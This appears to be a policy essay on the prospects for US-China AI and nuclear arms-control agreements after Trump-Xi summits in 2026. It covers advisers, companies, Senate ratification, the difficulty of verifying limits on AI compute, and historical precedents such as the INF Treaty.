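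The clearer change was in public alarm about AI. In September a researcher at Anthropic, an American AI company, resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks. Another of its researchers put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, also scaled back his company's development. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes these events as helping to set the stage for the summit. They would have given any president a reason to raise the subject with Xi.

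The schedule also predates the election. Trump and Xi had to meet in the autumn if they attended each other's summits, since China was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders in November and the United States was hosting the G20 in December. On 1 July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) had already reported that American officials saw Miami as a setting for the two men to meet. So the frequency of the meetings is poor evidence that Trump was using summits to distract voters.

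A better test of Trump's need for success is whether he offered more after the defeat than before it, and on AI he apparently did not. On 16 November, three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip that China could buy, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". In October 1987 Reagan likewise refused to trade away missile defence for a summit date. But Gorbachev was asking for that concession, and it isn't clear that Xi made the chips a condition of anything in Shenzhen.

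Trump had also passed up Putin's offer to keep observing New START's limits, an easier agreement that a president who wanted any agreement he could get would have taken. According to Kimball, the administration did not try to negotiate a successor to the treaty, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that included China.

Trump's conduct in Shenzhen is more ambiguous. Kimball thinks nuclear weapons were on the agenda because Trump insisted, and the summit was the first three-way meeting of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders. Trump returned with "no tangible diplomatic breakthroughs", according to ABC News' *Trump China trip* (2026). If he were using the summit to divert attention from political weakness at home, we would expect this mixture of ceremony and little substance. But he has talked about "denuclearization" since his first term, when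 he was in a different political position, and a first meeting of three rivals seldom produces much.

He also told Fox News that deep cuts were "a hard thing to do for me", one of the few remarks that touch on his freedom to act. He didn't explain it. He may have meant opposition at home, or simply that he thought the United States needed the weapons.

### Xi at home

Several theories predict that a weak Xi would want quieter relations with Washington, but there is little evidence that he is weak. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior military officers, among them He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. Only a powerful leader can remove a general of that rank, though Xi may also have been worried about the general's loyalty or honesty. Gorbachev was in a strong position when he replaced his defence minister in 1987, but four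 years later the new minister joined a coup against him.

Xi's public statements in 2026 show consistency more than urgency. In Washington he said that AI must remain "always under human control", and his government's account of the talks included a proposal that the two countries jointly prevent its misuse and abuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Three days after the visit, Beijing described dialogue with Washington as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). These statements show no sign of pressure from his own elite.

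Beijing also did not let American moves stop the Shenzhen meeting. On 16 November, the day of the new chip restrictions, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries would affect the summit. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, criticised closed and exclusive circles but said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Xi may have valued the meeting enough to overlook the restrictions, or he may have thought they mattered little. The second explanation fits Bessent's statement that China had ordered few H200 chips because it is building its own.

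### Advisers, companies and Congress

Within the administration, Bessent has been the main advocate of the talks. He worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, a week after the election, he said he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also said Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

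Bessent supports co-operation on accidents and misuse but not limits on capability. He says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He had voiced disagreement with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over restrictions on AI chips, but after Shenzhen he played this down and said that everyone was following Trump's instructions. If so, the decision rests with Trump, who told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and later that month said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

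The companies are internally divided. Amodei announced a slowdown but warned that Chinese firms might pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security. Altman wrote that competitive pressure should not justify recklessness. OpenAI also called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings. Trump and Xi announced something similar days later, but Bessent was already negotiating it, so the similarity doesn't show that OpenAI's lobbying produced the channel.

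The people with the best technical knowledge of missile treaties are mostly officials and military officers, such as the Joint Chiefs, whose support Miller thought essential. On AI, much of that knowledge belongs to companies that an agreement would regulate. Their support would influence legislators, who would have to ask what each company stood to gain. A company in the lead might welcome a cap that preserved its lead, while one that was behind might oppose the same cap as unsafe. An endorsement would be more informative if it came from a company that expected to lose money from the agreement.

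Sarah Kreps, who helped develop the idea of the ratification premium, sees a more basic obstacle. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

Congress has not had to take a position because the two governments have given it nothing to approve. A real limit would change that. American companies, not the armed forces, build the most capable models, and a promise to Xi would not by itself give a president the power to stop them. The president would need authority under an existing law or a new one. The rule requiring a treaty or legislation for militarily significant limits on forces or armaments might also apply, depending on whether lawyers consider a general-purpose model an armament.

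### Checking limits on AI

Bessent has mentioned several things that the two countries might share, but not how either would check the other. Missiles are comparatively easy to check. A launcher has a known length and location, satellites can photograph it, and inspectors can watch workers permanently destroy it by cutting it up, as they did under the INF Treaty.

An AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes and keep on a device that fits in a suitcase, so an inspector who sees a government delete one copy learns little about whether others exist. People may use the same model to write software for a bank or to plan an attack on a power grid, whereas intermediate-range missiles have no civilian use.

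AI chips are the closest equivalent to missiles, because factories make them in known numbers and the largest data centres use enough electricity to be hard to hide. But counting chips doesn't show how their owners use them. If an agreement banned any single training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 23 days. Inspectors who came once a year would find the right number of chips and could easily miss a violation.

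Inspectors would need to be at the data centres all the time or have instruments on the machines. The INF Treaty set a precedent by stationing inspectors permanently outside one missile plant in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, but those inspectors checked what came out of the gate. In a data centre they would have to know what was happening inside, where companies also keep their customers' data and their own trade secrets. Shultz worried in 1988 about what Soviet inspectors would see at American bases, and there would be more reason to worry here.

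Chinese companies can rent chips in third countries without importing any, which is why the restrictions of 16 November covered those chips. An agreement that counted only the chips on each country's soil would miss them. It would also need an estimate of how many chips China makes for itself.

A rule on human involvement is even harder to verify, because from outside, a strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that software ordered. The proof would be in command records, which no military shows to its rival, so neither government could be confident that the other was complying. The rule may still do some good, because it gives officers in each country a reason to design their systems around a human decision.

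Exchanging test methods is easier, and the two governments could begin without inspections. But a detailed test of whether a model can break into a power grid reveals something about how to break into one, so each side will probably share its least sensitive tests first.

### Conditions for an agreement

Earlier cases suggest several conditions that would make leaders more likely to agree to limits on AI systems or nuclear weapons, rather than only promise talks.

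| Condition | Basis | Does it hold in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A hawkish leader signs | Survey experiments, Reagan and the INF Treaty | On AI yes, on China less clearly |
| The agreement needs no two-thirds vote | The fate of SALT II and the test-ban treaty | For pledges yes, for limits uncertain |
| The leader can pay the sceptics | SALT II and New START | Partly |
| The monitoring suits the level of distrust | Vaynman's data on agreements | No |
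| The leader has time to finish | The INF Treaty and START | Yes, but only if serious talks start soon |
| The rival prefers this leader to the next | Panama in 1977, Gorbachev in 1987 | Unknown |
| Competing without limits looks costly | Nixon and missile defence | Only partly |

Trump's record on AI gives him some of a hawk's advantage. A president who has resisted guardrails and then accepts some signals to voters that he has learned of a serious danger, as Cukierman and Tommasi describe. His reputation on China is less useful. He showed Xi "unusual warmth" in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how his administration had earlier eased some of its AI chip controls. Voters who think he was always inclined to deal with Xi would learn less from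 his signing an agreement. Like the hawk in the experiments, he would also need his rival to respond well.

Everything the leaders have agreed so far falls within a president's own powers, but a nuclear treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate. The midterms may have made those votes slightly easier to get, as they did in 1986. Because a Republican vice-president breaks ties, Democratic control means that Republicans will hold at most 49 seats from January. If every Democrat supported a treaty, opponents would need 34 of those 49 Republicans (69%) to block it, compared with 34 of the 53 (64%) in the outgoing Senate. But the Democrats of 1987 had wanted the INF Treaty for years, and today's Democrats may not want an agreement with China as much. Many of them may also be unwilling to give Trump a success.

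Side payments are possible, but they work differently for AI. Carter and Obama offered sceptics more money for American weapons. Hawks on China tend to want tighter chip controls, and the restrictions of 16 November may have reassured some of them just before the summit, whether or not the administration intended that. These controls come at China's expense, so if Trump tightened them each time he made an accord with Xi, he could win votes at home but lose Xi's interest in a bigger one. Offering hawks research money or new military programmes instead would avoid this, although programmes that Beijing saw as threatening could have the same result. The spying controversy around Nvidia, in which China called the accusations a smear, makes it harder for Trump to offer Beijing better chips as compensation.

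Monitoring is the condition furthest from being met. Vaynman's findings suggest that rivals this distrustful need intrusive inspections, which are difficult to carry out for AI. The dialogue and the incident channel offer only a limited exchange of information. They are useful for accidents, which both governments want to hear about, but they would not reveal deliberate cheating. Nuclear weapons are easier to monitor because the methods exist, but China has never accepted inspections like those in New START and would probably see them as exposing its smaller force.

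Trump leaves office on 20 January 2029, about 25 months after the Miami summit. The INF Treaty took 15 months from Gorbachev's key concession to the Senate's vote, but the two sides had already been discussing the main terms for years. Fifteen months after Miami is March 2028, in the middle of the presidential primaries. SALT I, which started from almost nothing as AI limits would, took 30 months from the first meeting to signature. At that pace, Trump's successor would sign an AI agreement in June 2029. There is therefore enough time for a modest agreement, but probably not for an elaborate one unless negotiators start in the first half of 2027.

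The hardest condition to judge is whether Xi would rather settle with Trump than with the next president. He has some reason to prefer Trump, who has made four meetings in a year possible and has at times been willing to relax chip controls. A successor from either party might be less friendly. But Trump left the INF Treaty in his first term and later let New START lapse, so Beijing may doubt that he would keep an agreement, let alone bind his successor to it.

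Each government's willingness to sign also depends on whether it expects to be stronger later. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If Xi's advisers expect to close that gap, they would do better to wait, because a limit signed in 2027 would keep China in second place. The Soviets similarly had little reason in 1974 to accept a low limit on multiple warheads, which they were about to deploy. If Xi's advisers expect the gap to widen, they should want limits soon. The Americans have the opposite incentives, so the two governments are most likely to agree when both are unsure who is gaining.

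The last condition concerns what happens without an agreement. Nixon accepted limits on missile defence partly because Congress would not pay for it. Private investors pay for most AI development, so losing the Senate doesn't weaken Trump's position in an AI race the way the tied vote of 1969 weakened Nixon's on missile defence. The companies' own slowdowns come closer to having that effect. If American firms held back for safety's sake while Chinese firms did not, the United States would give up less by accepting a mutual limit, which could then become attractive even to a president who wants above all to win. But Amodei's warning about China suggests that the companies would be tempted to speed up again before then.
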